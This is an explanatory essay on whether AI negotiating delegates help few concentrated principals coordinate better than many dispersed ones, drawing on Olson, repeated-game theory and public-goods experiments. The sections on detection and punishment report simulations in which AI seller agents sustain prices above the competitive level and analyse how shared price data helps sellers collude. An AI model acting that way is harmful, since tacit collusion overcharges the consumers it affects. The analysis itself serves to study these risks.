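# Why concentrated principals may coordinate their AI delegates better than dispersed ones

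## Few principals, many principals and the agents that act for them

Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake usually act together more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Four manufacturers may keep a price high for years while the thousands of customers who pay it never organise against them. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave the classic account of this pattern. AI agents, software systems that can search, negotiate and buy on someone's behalf, are beginning to work for people and firms on both sides of such conflicts. Researchers disagree about whether these agents will increase the small group's advantage or reduce it.

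### Principals and delegates

In economics, a *principal* is someone who hands a decision to somebody else, the agent. Shareholders who leave the running of a firm to its managers are principals, and so are citizens who elect a representative. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), economists worry that the agent may pursue aims other than the principal's, and that the principal often cannot see what the agent is doing.

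The terms "principal" and "agent" apply fairly easily to AI. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. In the paper, a principal is anyone who deploys such an agent, including a shopper looking for a better price or a platform that provides a service agent for its customers. States can be principals too. An AI agent that decides or negotiates for a principal is that principal's *delegate*.

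A price-comparison tool shows a buyer ten offers and leaves the rest to the buyer, whereas a delegate contacts the sellers, haggles and closes the deal. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that delegation makes AI agents different from earlier technologies in two respects. One user can run many agents at once, which is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better instrument. Delegates also deal directly with each other, so a contest that used to depend on people's own choices may depend on how their agents perform.

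Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a small market in San Francisco in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. The company's model, Claude, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings, made offers and settled prices without human approval. They struck 186 deals worth a little over 4,000 dollars, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned because it did not know enough about him, not because it had a hidden agenda.

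Better interviews might prevent that sort of mistake, but they would not solve the main difficulty for large groups, which arises between principals rather than between a principal and a delegate. Thousands of perfectly loyal delegates may still fail to get their principals something that every principal wants.

### Four sellers and 40,000 buyers

Suppose that 4 sellers supply a product to 40,000 buyers who pay monthly, and that each seller has 10,000 customers. The sellers keep the price 5 dollars a month above the competitive level. If the higher price leads nobody to buy less, each buyer loses 60 dollars a year, the buyers together lose 2.4 million dollars, and each seller gains 600,000 dollars. The sellers may have secretly agreed on the price, or they may have arrived at it without any agreement or communication, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

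For the sellers, the high price is a *collective good*. Olson defines this as a good that, if one member of a group enjoys it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others, so every member benefits whether or not they helped to provide it. A good is collective only in relation to a particular group. Olson observes that a parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. He also notes that a tariff can be a collective good for the industry that asked for it, while its removal is a collective good for the industry's customers. Similarly, the buyers' collective good in our example is the end of the overcharge, which every buyer would enjoy, including those who did nothing to bring it about.

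Members of a group all want the benefit, but each would rather the others paid for it. Suppose a complaint to the competition authority would cost 20,000 dollars in legal fees and would certainly bring the price down. The fees are less than 1 percent of what the buyers together lose in a year, and an even split would come to 50 cents each. But a buyer who paid the whole bill would spend 20,000 dollars to save 60 dollars a year, and would save the same amount if others paid instead. Taking a share of a collective good while leaving others to pay for it is called *free-riding*.

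The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two kinds of damage this temptation can do. Sometimes a few members contribute and the rest free-ride, so the group gets its good but produces it inefficiently. Sometimes nobody contributes and the good is never produced, in which case nobody is free-riding, strictly speaking, because there is no good to benefit from. The 40,000 buyers are in the second situation as long as no one files the complaint.

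Sellers also have a free-rider problem, though in a different form. The buyers need somebody to put in money or time, whereas the sellers need each of the four to forgo a profitable secret discount that would draw customers away from the other three. Each seller would profit most if its rivals kept their prices up while it cut its own. So if the sellers do better than the buyers, it is because they manage the problem better.

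The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century explanation of why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not agree on such a project, because they would find it hard to work out so complicated a plan and harder to carry it out, with each looking for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

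Hume's passage combines two obstacles that modern writers separate. Working out the plan is a *coordination problem* in the narrow sense, in which people who want the same outcome miss it for lack of information, like friends who go to different meeting points. The search for excuses is a *collective action problem*, in which people's separate interests conflict with the outcome that would be better for all of them. From here on, "coordination" covers both, but the distinction still matters because a delegate that can exchange messages with thousands of others in a second clearly helps with the first obstacle, while its effect on the second is much less obvious.

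### Number of members and size of stake

*Concentrated principals* are few and each has a large stake in the outcome, while *dispersed principals* are many and each has a small stake. The number of principals and the size of their stakes can vary separately. In Olson's example of property owners who lobby for a tax cut, the owner of vast estates saves far more than the owner of a modest cottage, so counting the members of the group is not enough to show how much each has at stake.

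In the example, the sellers are fewer than the buyers and each has more at stake, but these two differences can occur separately. If one of the 40,000 buyers is a hospital chain that makes a quarter of all purchases, the number of buyers stays the same, but that buyer loses 600,000 dollars a year, exactly what each seller gains. In a tiny market where four households each overpay by 60 dollars a year, the group is as small as the group of sellers, but none of its members has much reason to spend a weekend on the problem. An experiment that varies only the number of agents therefore tests only one of the two differences.

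### Measuring the gap

The *coordination gap* measures the difference between the two sides, and so shows whether AI delegates widen or narrow it. It is the share of its possible joint gain that the concentrated group secures, minus the share that the dispersed group secures through its own joint action. A group's possible joint gain is what it would gain if its members acted as one. For the sellers, this is the full 2.4 million dollars a year, assuming that even a single firm owning all four businesses could not hold the price more than 5 dollars above the competitive level. For the buyers, it is also 2.4 million dollars, the whole overcharge.

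| Situation | Overcharge per buyer per month | Sellers' share | Buyers' share | Coordination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers hold the price; buyers do nothing | 5 dollars | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Sellers undercut one another; buyers do nothing | 2 dollars | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Buyers bargain together and win back 2 dollars | 3 dollars | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

When the sellers undercut one another, each buyer saves 36 dollars a year, but the buyers' share stays at zero because the saving comes from the sellers' rivalry and the buyers have organised nothing themselves. The gap would widen from 40 points to 100 if delegates helped the sellers stop undercutting, and would narrow from 100 points to 20 if delegates helped the buyers bargain as a bloc against united sellers.

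The cost of organising has to come off the gain. Winning back 2 dollars a month is worth 960,000 dollars a year to the buyers. If keeping them organised cost 240,000 dollars a year, they would be left with 720,000, or 30 percent of their possible gain, and the gap would be 30 points instead of 20. This matters particularly for AI delegates because they might make organising cheaper without making it more successful.

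The gap can widen even when the dispersed group becomes better off. The two groups in the example fight over the same money, but other groups have unrelated aims. Suppose a handful of firms go from securing 60 percent of their possible joint gain to 95 percent, while a large patients' association that wants something different goes from 5 percent to 20. The patients get four times as much as before, although the gap grows from 55 points to 75. A narrow gap is not good in itself either, since buyers and sellers who both secure none of their possible gain have a gap of zero.

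### Two expectations

AI delegates may be most useful to principals who are already organised. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects corporate AIs to work as a cohesive whole while individuals' AIs, each loyal to a different person, struggle to coordinate.

Others expect the opposite, that negotiation will become cheap enough for large groups to organise. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a bargaining coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to sharply reduce the costs of negotiating and enforcing agreements, as does Obadia (2026) in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA.

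### Equal, better or earlier delegates

People who argue about this often have different changes in mind. In the first, every principal, including the four sellers and the 40,000 buyers, gets a delegate of the same quality on the same day. If the gap then changes, the cause must be how a group's size and stakes interact with delegation, which is the core of the disagreement between the two expectations. Principals with equally good delegates may still have different numbers of them. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents a user can run as a separate source of advantage, and Kulveit considers the case in which corporations have more delegates than individuals do, but not stronger ones.

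A second change is that one side gets better delegates. Early evidence on the effect is mixed. In simulated consumer negotiations, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers in negotiations where both sides had strong agents. When Anthropic randomly assigned some of its employees a smaller Claude model, the larger model sold the same item for about 2.70 dollars more and paid about 2.50 dollars less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) interprets the early studies as showing predictable losses for the worse-equipped party. But in the supply-chain simulations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini earned its buyer 3,349 dollars per deal, compared with 2,059 for GPT-5.2, excluding deals in which either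 party accepted a loss. The smaller model failed to close more often and sometimes agreed to bad terms, but it still came out ahead on average, at 2,782 dollars. The more capable model tended to settle for an even split.

All of these results concern individual deals, so they provide little evidence about whether 40,000 buyers can act together, though they can easily be mistaken for evidence that the buyers cannot. If the product in the example cost 50 dollars a month, a 2 percent penalty for weak delegates would add a dollar to each bill. An observer would see the overcharge rise from 5 dollars to 6 and might conclude that the sellers were coordinating more closely, when the extra dollar came only from buyers' weaker bargaining in each separate deal.

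Third, the gap can depend on when each side gets delegates. Suppose the sellers have been undercutting one another, get delegates a year before the buyers do, and use them to restore the full overcharge. During that year the gap would widen from 40 points to 100, costing the buyers 1.44 million dollars. It might close again once the buyers had delegates, but it might not if the sellers had spent the year tying customers into long contracts. Krier concedes that access could be unequal in the short run and proposes publicly funded baseline agents, modeled on public defenders. Even then, as Sharp and colleagues point out, people with access to a delegate may not be able to use it well. The side that gets delegates second may therefore be further behind than its date of access suggests.

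### The mechanisms

Five mechanisms affect whether the gap widens or narrows. A member's private stake determines whether acting is worthwhile for that member. Detection and punishment determine whether members who defect get away with it. Bargaining costs limit how many principals can reach an agreement and what they can promise one another. A *shared delegate*, meaning one agent or one vendor's system that decides for several principals, could replace negotiation among members, but they would have to trust it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies AI agents that face this choice when they can save costs by joining a group under a single centre. Finally, market access limits where a delegate can bargain, because the company that runs a market decides whether to let it in.

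## How private stakes and group size decide who acts

Olson's theory starts with the individual group member, who will pay for a collective good alone only if their own benefit exceeds its whole cost. Olson also writes this condition as *F* > *C*/*V*, where *F* is the member's fraction of the group's total benefit, *V* is the total benefit and *C* is the cost.

Suppose the legislature is about to vote on a cap that would end the sellers' overcharge, and either side could win the vote with a 200,000-dollar campaign if the other side did not campaign. That cost is a twelfth of the 2.4 million dollars at stake each year. Each seller gets a quarter of its group's benefit, so a single seller would spend 200,000 dollars to keep 600,000. Each buyer would get one 40,000th of its group's benefit, or 60 dollars, so no buyer would pay for the campaign alone, just as none would pay for the 20,000-dollar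 complaint.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described this idea before Olson. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes his example of a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. Pareto expected the recipient to fight hard for the measure, the thousand to resist weakly, and the measure to pass.

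Even a member who does pay usually spends less than would be best for the group. Suppose again that a hospital chain makes a quarter of all purchases and so would fund the buyers' campaign alone. If more campaigning could win a better cap, the chain would get only 25 cents of each extra dollar the buyers gained, so it would stop once another dollar of spending brought the buyers less than 4 dollars. The buyers as a whole would benefit from more spending until another dollar brought in only one. The smaller buyers would add nothing, because the chain would already have paid for more campaigning than any of them would buy. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he denies that the word carries any moral conclusion. He thought it might explain why large countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

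### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classifies groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a *privileged* group, at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole cost, so the group will probably get the collective good without any organisation. The four sellers are a privileged group for the campaign, and so are the buyers if they include the hospital chain.

In an *intermediate* group, nobody would pay alone, but members can tell who is contributing. Ten buyers with 60,000 dollars each at stake would be such a group. They could split the cost at 20,000 dollars each. If one dropped out, the others would each have to pay about 22,200 and might drop out too, which gives each member some reason to keep paying. Olson thought such a group might succeed or fail.

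A *latent* group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. Nobody reacts when a member doesn't contribute, so members have no reason to. Olson argues that a latent group acts only if its members face *selective incentives*, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributed. Taxes and compulsory union membership rely on penalties, but a buyers' association could offer a reward. An equal share of the campaign would cost each buyer 5 dollars, so a members-only discount worth 8 dollars would make joining worthwhile even for a buyer with no interest in the campaign. Olson believed that the most powerful lobbies attracted their members through benefits like these rather than through their legislative successes.

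The same members can also find one collective good easy to provide and another hard. Firms can lobby without every firm's help, because a firm that stays out takes nothing away from the rest. But nearly all of them have to take part in holding a price up, because a firm that stays out can expand its sales at the others' expense. The four sellers could therefore easily fund a campaign and still fail to keep their price where they want it.

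### What a cheaper campaign changes

Suppose that AI makes campaigning much cheaper and that all 40,000 buyers have the same stake.

| Cost of campaign | One seller's net gain from paying alone | One buyer's net gain from paying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 dollars | 400,000 dollars | −199,940 dollars |
| 2,000 dollars | 598,000 dollars | −1,940 dollars |
| 20 dollars | 599,980 dollars | 40 dollars |

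If the cost of organising falls a hundredfold, from 200,000 dollars to 2,000, there is still no buyer willing to pay it alone. The sellers, who would have campaigned anyway, save 198,000 dollars. After costs, they keep almost 100 percent of their possible gain, up from 92 percent, while the buyers still get none of theirs. Cheaper organising has therefore widened the coordination gap by about 8 percentage points.

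A buyer has a reason to act alone only once the cost drops below 60 dollars, less than a three-thousandth of what it was. At 20 dollars, one buyer would spend 20 to save 60, and the other 39,999 would also benefit. Cheaper organising therefore starts to close the gap only once the cost falls below a threshold. For self-interested buyers acting alone, that threshold is the largest stake any of them has.

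Olson grants in a footnote that a large group could get a small amount of a collective good if the good were so cheap that any one member would pay for it, but he dismisses the case as "surely empirically trivial". People who expect AI to empower large groups are in effect assuming that this exception will become common.

Each of the 40,000 buyers might wait for another to spend the 20 dollars. Olson did not expect members to keep making that mistake for long, and everyday experience supports him. Oliver and Marwell (1988) give the example of a power cut in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. Many people leave it to others to phone the electricity company, but somebody nearly always calls, and the company usually gets more calls when the outage affects more people.

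### Large groups with unequal members

The threshold depends on the largest stake in the group, and a bigger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually large one. Oliver and Marwell base their objection to Olson on this point. They agree that size hurts when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. Suppose a member of a university department buys a 500-dollar computer terminal that everyone in the department must be allowed to use. The buyer gets a tenth of full access in a department of 10 but only a hundredth in a department of 100. But the cost of many political goods doesn't rise this way. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand, and in that case the number of other beneficiaries doesn't affect whether paying for it is worthwhile for any one company.

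When the cost of a good is fixed, a larger group can be more likely to provide it. Suppose that one person in 100 is willing and able to pay for the good alone. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for a group of 10, over 60 percent for a group of 100, and close to certainty for a group of 1,000. Oliver and Marwell also show that a larger group may need fewer contributors. They imagine computer users who want a 125-dollar software package and would each give 5 dollars on average. If everyone would give exactly 5 dollars, buying the package takes 25 people. If the amounts vary, with a few people willing to give much more, it takes 15 people in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000.

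The same reasoning changes the calculation for the buyers. Once the campaign costs 2,000 dollars, a clinic that pays for 34 subscriptions would save 2,040 dollars a year and could fund it alone. If one buyer in 10,000 is that large, a group of 40,000 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one, compared with about 10 percent for a group of 1,000. So a hundredfold cut in costs could be enough if the buyers' stakes are unequal enough. If everyone's stake is equally small, Oliver and Marwell expect no collective action, whatever the size of the group. They think a few wealthy people get what they want mainly because of their wealth rather than their small number.

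### When both sides campaign

At 20 dollars, both the sellers and buyers would campaign, and the outcome would depend on how hard each side tried. In Esteban and Ray's model of such contests, a group's chance of winning equals its share of the competing groups' total effort, and each member chooses how much effort to make while taking everyone else's as given.

The result depends on how quickly the burden of extra effort grows as a person does more. Esteban and Ray measure this with an elasticity, α, the percentage by which the burden of one more unit of effort rises when a person's effort rises by 1 percent. At α = 0, the hundredth hour is as burdensome as the first, which is in effect Olson's assumption. At α = 1, doubling a person's effort doubles the burden of the next hour. Esteban and Ray prove that when α is above 1, larger groups are more likely to win even if the prize is a fixed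 sum that the winners have to divide. If part of the prize is worth as much to each member however large the group is, larger groups can have the advantage at lower values of α too.

For a contest over $2.4 million between 4 sellers and 40,000 buyers, their equations imply that the buyers' chance of winning is 10,000^((α − 1)/(α + 1)) times the sellers' chance.

| α | Buyers' chance relative to sellers' |
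|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 22 |
| 1 | Even |
| 2 | 22 to 1 |

A larger group has an advantage when α is high because giving the first few minutes of their time is almost no burden for anyone, and 40,000 people have many more of these easy minutes than four. But this calculation favors the buyers because it omits the fixed cost of getting started, which stops them in Olson's theory. It also assumes that extra effort becomes burdensome as quickly for a firm as for a household, although a firm can hire more staff. Esteban and Ray show that when the prize is a fixed sum, each member's expected payoff falls as the group grows, even where the group's chance of winning rises.

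They expect the burden of contributing to rise steeply where people give their own time or cannot easily borrow, so they predict large groups in disputes over welfare or public job training, and small ones in disputes over tariffs. AI delegates could weaken this advantage of numbers. Each hour a person gives up is harder to spare than the last, whereas an agent's hundredth hour of work costs about as much as its first. If agents take over most of the campaigning, α moves towards zero, where the sellers almost always win. Cheaper agents would not prevent this, because in the model an equal price cut for both sides leaves their relative chances unchanged.

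### Experiments with up to 100 people

Economists study free-riding with a game in which each player receives money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. The *marginal per capita return* is the amount a player gets back from each dollar they contribute. In a group of 100 with a return of 0.04, each dollar contributed pays 4 cents to every player, so the group receives 4 dollars and the giver loses 96 cents. Private and common interests conflict whenever the return is less than 1 but more than 1 divided by the number of players.

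For the campaign, the equivalent figure is a member's own benefit divided by the campaign's cost. If the campaign costs 200,000 dollars, this return is 3 for a seller and 0.0003 for a buyer. Under Olson's rule, a member pays for the campaign alone only if their return is above 1.

Members of larger groups often get lower returns, so comparing small and large groups cannot by itself show whether group size or individual stakes made the difference. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two effects using groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups free-rode more when their return was lower, but the number of players had no significant effect when the return was the same.

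Six years later, *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the game to groups of 40 and 100. At a return of 0.30, these groups contributed a bigger share of their money than groups of 4 and 10 did, and at 0.75 size made no difference. Most players were students who earned course credit and made their ten decisions over several weeks, but contributions were at least as high in a few 40-person sessions that paid cash. However, a member of a really large group could expect a return far below 0.30. When Isaac and colleagues lowered the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions dwindled over the rounds.

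In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested such low returns in larger groups by linking four German laboratories over the internet. Players received 1.20 euros in each of ten rounds.

| Players | Return | Share contributed, round 1 | Share contributed, round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
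| 60 | 0.04 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 did not contribute significantly less than groups of 8 with a return six times as high. Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions by about 9 percentage points, whereas adding 40 players raised them by 2 or 3. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when it is obvious that everyone gains from cooperation, which they measure by how far the return exceeds the minimum at which contributing benefits the group. The return exceeds that minimum by the same amount in groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, which contributed 12 and 13 percent respectively.

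Field evidence does not show a steady decline with size either. *Group Size and Collective Action* finds that, among 21 villages that guard community forests in the Indian Himalayas, medium-sized villages organised this monitoring much more successfully than small or large ones.

The experiments rule out the strictest reading of Olson, that members of large groups with tiny stakes give nothing. They are weaker evidence that the 40,000 buyers could fund a 200,000-dollar campaign. By the last round, players in the large groups were contributing less than a tenth of their money, and even the lowest return Weimann and colleagues tested was more than sixty times the buyers' return of 0.0003.

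If the campaign cost only 2,000 dollars, the buyers' return would be 0.03, within the range of the experiments, and they would need to raise 5 cents each. If every buyer set aside a dollar and gave a tenth of it, they would collect 4,000 dollars, twice the cost. So a group whose members are somewhat generous may succeed even when the cost is well above what one selfish member would pay alone. But the students in the experiments were already taking part, knew the payoffs and had to make a choice, whereas somebody would still have to find the buyers, explain the overcharge and ask them for money.

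### What a delegate changes and what it leaves alone

Delegates could reduce the time and money that much of that work takes. Olson counts it as a cost of organising, which is added to the direct cost of the campaign and covers communication among members, bargaining, and setting up and staffing an organisation. Few people will spend an evening finding out whether 5 dollars on a monthly bill is justified, but a delegate could check every bill. Delegates could also help members with large stakes find one another. Oliver and Marwell point out that if social ties were random, five people who would each give a million dollars to a geology museum would probably never meet. A delegate that can query thousands of other delegates might find them, or find the clinic with 34 subscriptions. Delegates could also administer the collection of small sums from 40,000 people.

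None of this changes each buyer's benefit, which is still 60 dollars a year, so the temptation to free-ride remains. With the campaign at 200,000 dollars, a buyer who withholds a 5-dollar share keeps the 5 dollars and, at a return of 0.0003, gives up about 0.15 cents in benefit. A delegate instructed to minimise its owner's costs would withhold the money, and might do so more consistently than a person who feels some obligation to contribute. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents behave this way. If they do, delegation could make the buyers easier to organise but remove some of the generosity that kept contributions above zero in the human experiments.

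Delegates could change what a buyer gets in return for contributing if they made new kinds of agreement practical. Cheap record-keeping would make it easier to limit a discount to members who had paid, which is an example of what Olson calls a selective incentive. Delegates might also exchange promises that bind only if enough other buyers make them, so one buyer's promise of 5 dollars could determine whether thousands of others have to pay theirs.

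## Detecting and punishing defectors as numbers grow

The usual explanation for why each of the four sellers resists undercutting the other three is that they will compete again next month. A large stake does not explain this by itself. In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same choice each round and can react to what happened earlier.

One way to react is a *trigger strategy*, in which a seller keeps its price up as long as everyone else does and drops to the competitive price for good once anyone undercuts. The threat deters only sellers who care enough about later months. Economists measure how much a player cares about the future with the *discount factor*, *d*, the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At *d* = 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the month after is worth 81 cents.

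The main result about such games is the *folk theorem*. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives a version in which players who are patient enough and see each other's actions perfectly can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Full cooperation is usually one such outcome, but so are many worse ones, so the theorem doesn't show that players will cooperate.

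### How patient the sellers have to be

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition under which identical firms selling the same product can keep their price high. In our example, the overcharge brings in 200,000 dollars a month. If all four sellers keep the price high, each gets 50,000 dollars every month, which is worth 50,000 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …), or 50,000/(1 − *d*). A seller that undercuts by a cent takes every customer and collects almost the full 200,000 for one month, then nothing extra once the others retaliate. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if 50,000/(1 − *d*) is at least 200,000, so *d* must be at least 0.75.

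For *n* sellers sharing a total profit of π, the condition is (π/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ π, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor that sustains the price | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

Extra sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take from the others. If shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to defect. A seller with a share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep colluding, so a seller with 5 percent of the market must be as patient in a group of four as in a group of 20 equal sellers.

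Some kinds of cooperation, however, need no more patience in a larger group. Take a buyers' association that wins back 2 dollars a month for each member and costs each member 50 cents a month to run. Suppose everyone can see every payment, and the association dissolves as soon as one member fails to pay. Skipping a payment saves 50 cents once and then costs 1.50 dollars a month, so paying is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.25, whether the association has 40 members or 40,000. Wolitzky makes the general point that, with perfect observation, the patience required need not rise with group size as long as the gain from defecting doesn't.

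People in larger groups may still be less willing to try cooperating. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) studied human players in a repeated game. When cooperating cost 9 dollars, it found that about 50 percent cooperated at the start in pairs but only 3.5 percent in groups of four. When cooperating cost 1 dollar, 79 percent cooperated at the start in groups of four and 36 percent in groups of ten. In a larger group, each person has more people who they may doubt will cooperate. Conditional promises between delegates might reduce those doubts.

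### Responding within the hour

The discount factor depends on how long a round lasts, because people discount a month's delay more than an hour's. If the interest rate per round is *R*, the sellers' condition becomes *n* ≤ 1 + 1/*R*. At 10 percent annual interest, the condition allows about 11 sellers if rivals take a year to respond, 120 if they take a month, 3,650 if they take a day and 87,600 if they take an hour.

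On this calculation, fast delegates would help large groups but not small ones. Four sellers could keep their price up even if rivals took three years to respond to a price cut, so they wouldn't need agents that reprice every hour, but several thousand sellers would.

Buyers can also undermine collusion by placing large, infrequent orders, which give each seller more to gain from undercutting its rivals and delay any retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this purpose.

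However, the relevant delay is how long sellers take to detect a deviation, not how long they take to change a price. If sellers can reprice hourly but learn about each other's discounts only from quarterly figures, the limit is about 41 sellers rather than 87,600, and if they never learn about the discounts, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter anyone.

### Secret discounts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a price agreement is a problem of information. Rivals can match an open price cut, so secret cuts are the serious danger to the agreement. Suppose each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to a rival. If a seller offers the discount to 100 customers, the chance that a rival finds out is 63 percent, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain.

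A seller in our example therefore can't secretly undercut its rivals when selling to thousands of households, but it could when selling to the hospital chain. Stigler predicted that collusion would often hold against small buyers even where it failed against large ones. He cited a study of steel prices in 1939, in which very large customers got bigger discounts off the published price than smaller ones. Dispersion thus makes it easier for sellers to collude against buyers, as well as harder for buyers to organise.

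If only one customer in 10,000 let a discount slip, a seller could offer it to 100 buyers with a 1 percent risk of discovery. A buyer's agent could raise that risk by repeating every offer to other sellers in the hope that they will match it, or lower it by keeping offers confidential. Stigler expected collusion to work best against buyers who fully report the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. So if buyers' delegates publish their quotes to help each other, they may also make it easier for colluding sellers to catch defectors.

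When sellers don't communicate, each has to infer cheating from lost customers. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before the losses looked suspicious, in a market with 100 large buyers, 90 percent of whom normally stay with their supplier. With four sellers, the price-cutter could take about 6 percent of an average seller's business from each rival, or 17 percent in all. With ten sellers, it could take nearly as much from each, for a total of about 50 percent. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the total would fall to 29 percent. AI delegates could compare such records in seconds, but the collusion would then involve communication.

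### Bad luck that looks like cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple version with two sellers, each of which sees only its own price and sales. In some months there is no demand, so a seller with no customers can't tell whether this is one of those months or its rival has undercut it. If the sellers excused every month without sales, cheating would be safe. They therefore have to start a price war after every such month, even though nobody has cheated, and keep it going just long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

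Their equations extend easily to more sellers. The table assumes monthly rounds, 10 percent annual interest and demand that disappears in one month out of 20. The last column compares the sellers' average profit with what they would earn if they never fought a price war.

| Sellers | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 91% |
| 4 | 4 months | 83% |
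| 10 | 20 months | 50% |
| 20 | No price war is long enough | 0% |

With perfect observation, about 120 sellers could hold the price under these conditions. In this model, uncertainty about who cheated therefore ends collusion at a much smaller number of sellers than impatience alone would.

If delegates let sellers see the prices their rivals actually charge, the sellers would no longer need price wars. The four sellers' share would rise from 83 percent to 100, which would widen the coordination gap by 17 points if the buyers stayed unorganised. The change would be even larger in industries that currently have too many sellers to collude. Early simulations suggest that such information also helps AI sellers keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two patient sellers' prices were 22 percent above the competitive level when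 both had the same data, but only 7 percent above when one had less access to its rival's past prices.

When information about players' actions stays noisy, letting players act or receive information more often can make cooperation harder. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods during which players are committed to an action, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shorter periods and shorter lags make less possible when the interest rate is small.

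Reacting faster might not help. Suppose a seller normally loses about 300 customers a month, give or take 17, and a rival's secret discount would raise that to 400. The seller could detect the discount from the monthly figures. But in an hour it would lose an average of 0.42 customers without the discount and 0.56 with it, and in most hours it would lose none in either case. An agent that retaliated based on hourly figures would keep starting price wars by mistake, while one that waited for a month of data could respond only monthly. Wolitzky cites a proof by Sannikov and Skrzypacz that even two firms cannot collude if they adjust their output very frequently and see only a noisy signal of each other's actions.

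### Punishing everyone or punishing one member

Noise does more damage to the buyers' association. Suppose 1 in 100 monthly payments fails by accident because a card has expired or a member forgot. An association of 40 would have a 67 percent chance of a month without a failed payment. An association of 40,000 would have about 400 failures every month, so a rule that dissolved it after the first failure would end it immediately.

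The association could instead dissolve only if more than 440 payments failed. Chance alone would then end it about one month in 50, while one buyer's skipped payment would push the total past that limit only about one month in 380. At 10 percent annual interest, a buyer who skipped would save 50 cents and lose an average of about 14 cents in future benefits. No other limit works much better, because a stricter one makes accidental collapse more likely and a looser one makes each buyer's payment matter less.

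Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. If members' errors are independent, rewarding or punishing everyone together can work only if players' patience rises roughly exponentially with the size of the group. This practically rules out collective punishment in large groups, however good the monitoring is.

Sanctions aimed at individual defectors are much less demanding, but they need information about individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible when the information available per member is very small relative to the discount rate. A market price, or the total an association has raised, is a single figure, so it reveals less about each person as the group grows. A ratings system avoids this problem because every member has a separate rating.

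The records don't have to be complete. Suppose the association checked 400 randomly chosen members each month and expelled those who had deliberately skipped a payment. Expulsion would cost a member $1.50 a month indefinitely, a loss worth about $180 today. Skipping a payment would save a member 50 cents, but a 1 percent chance of being checked and expelled would make the expected loss $1.80.

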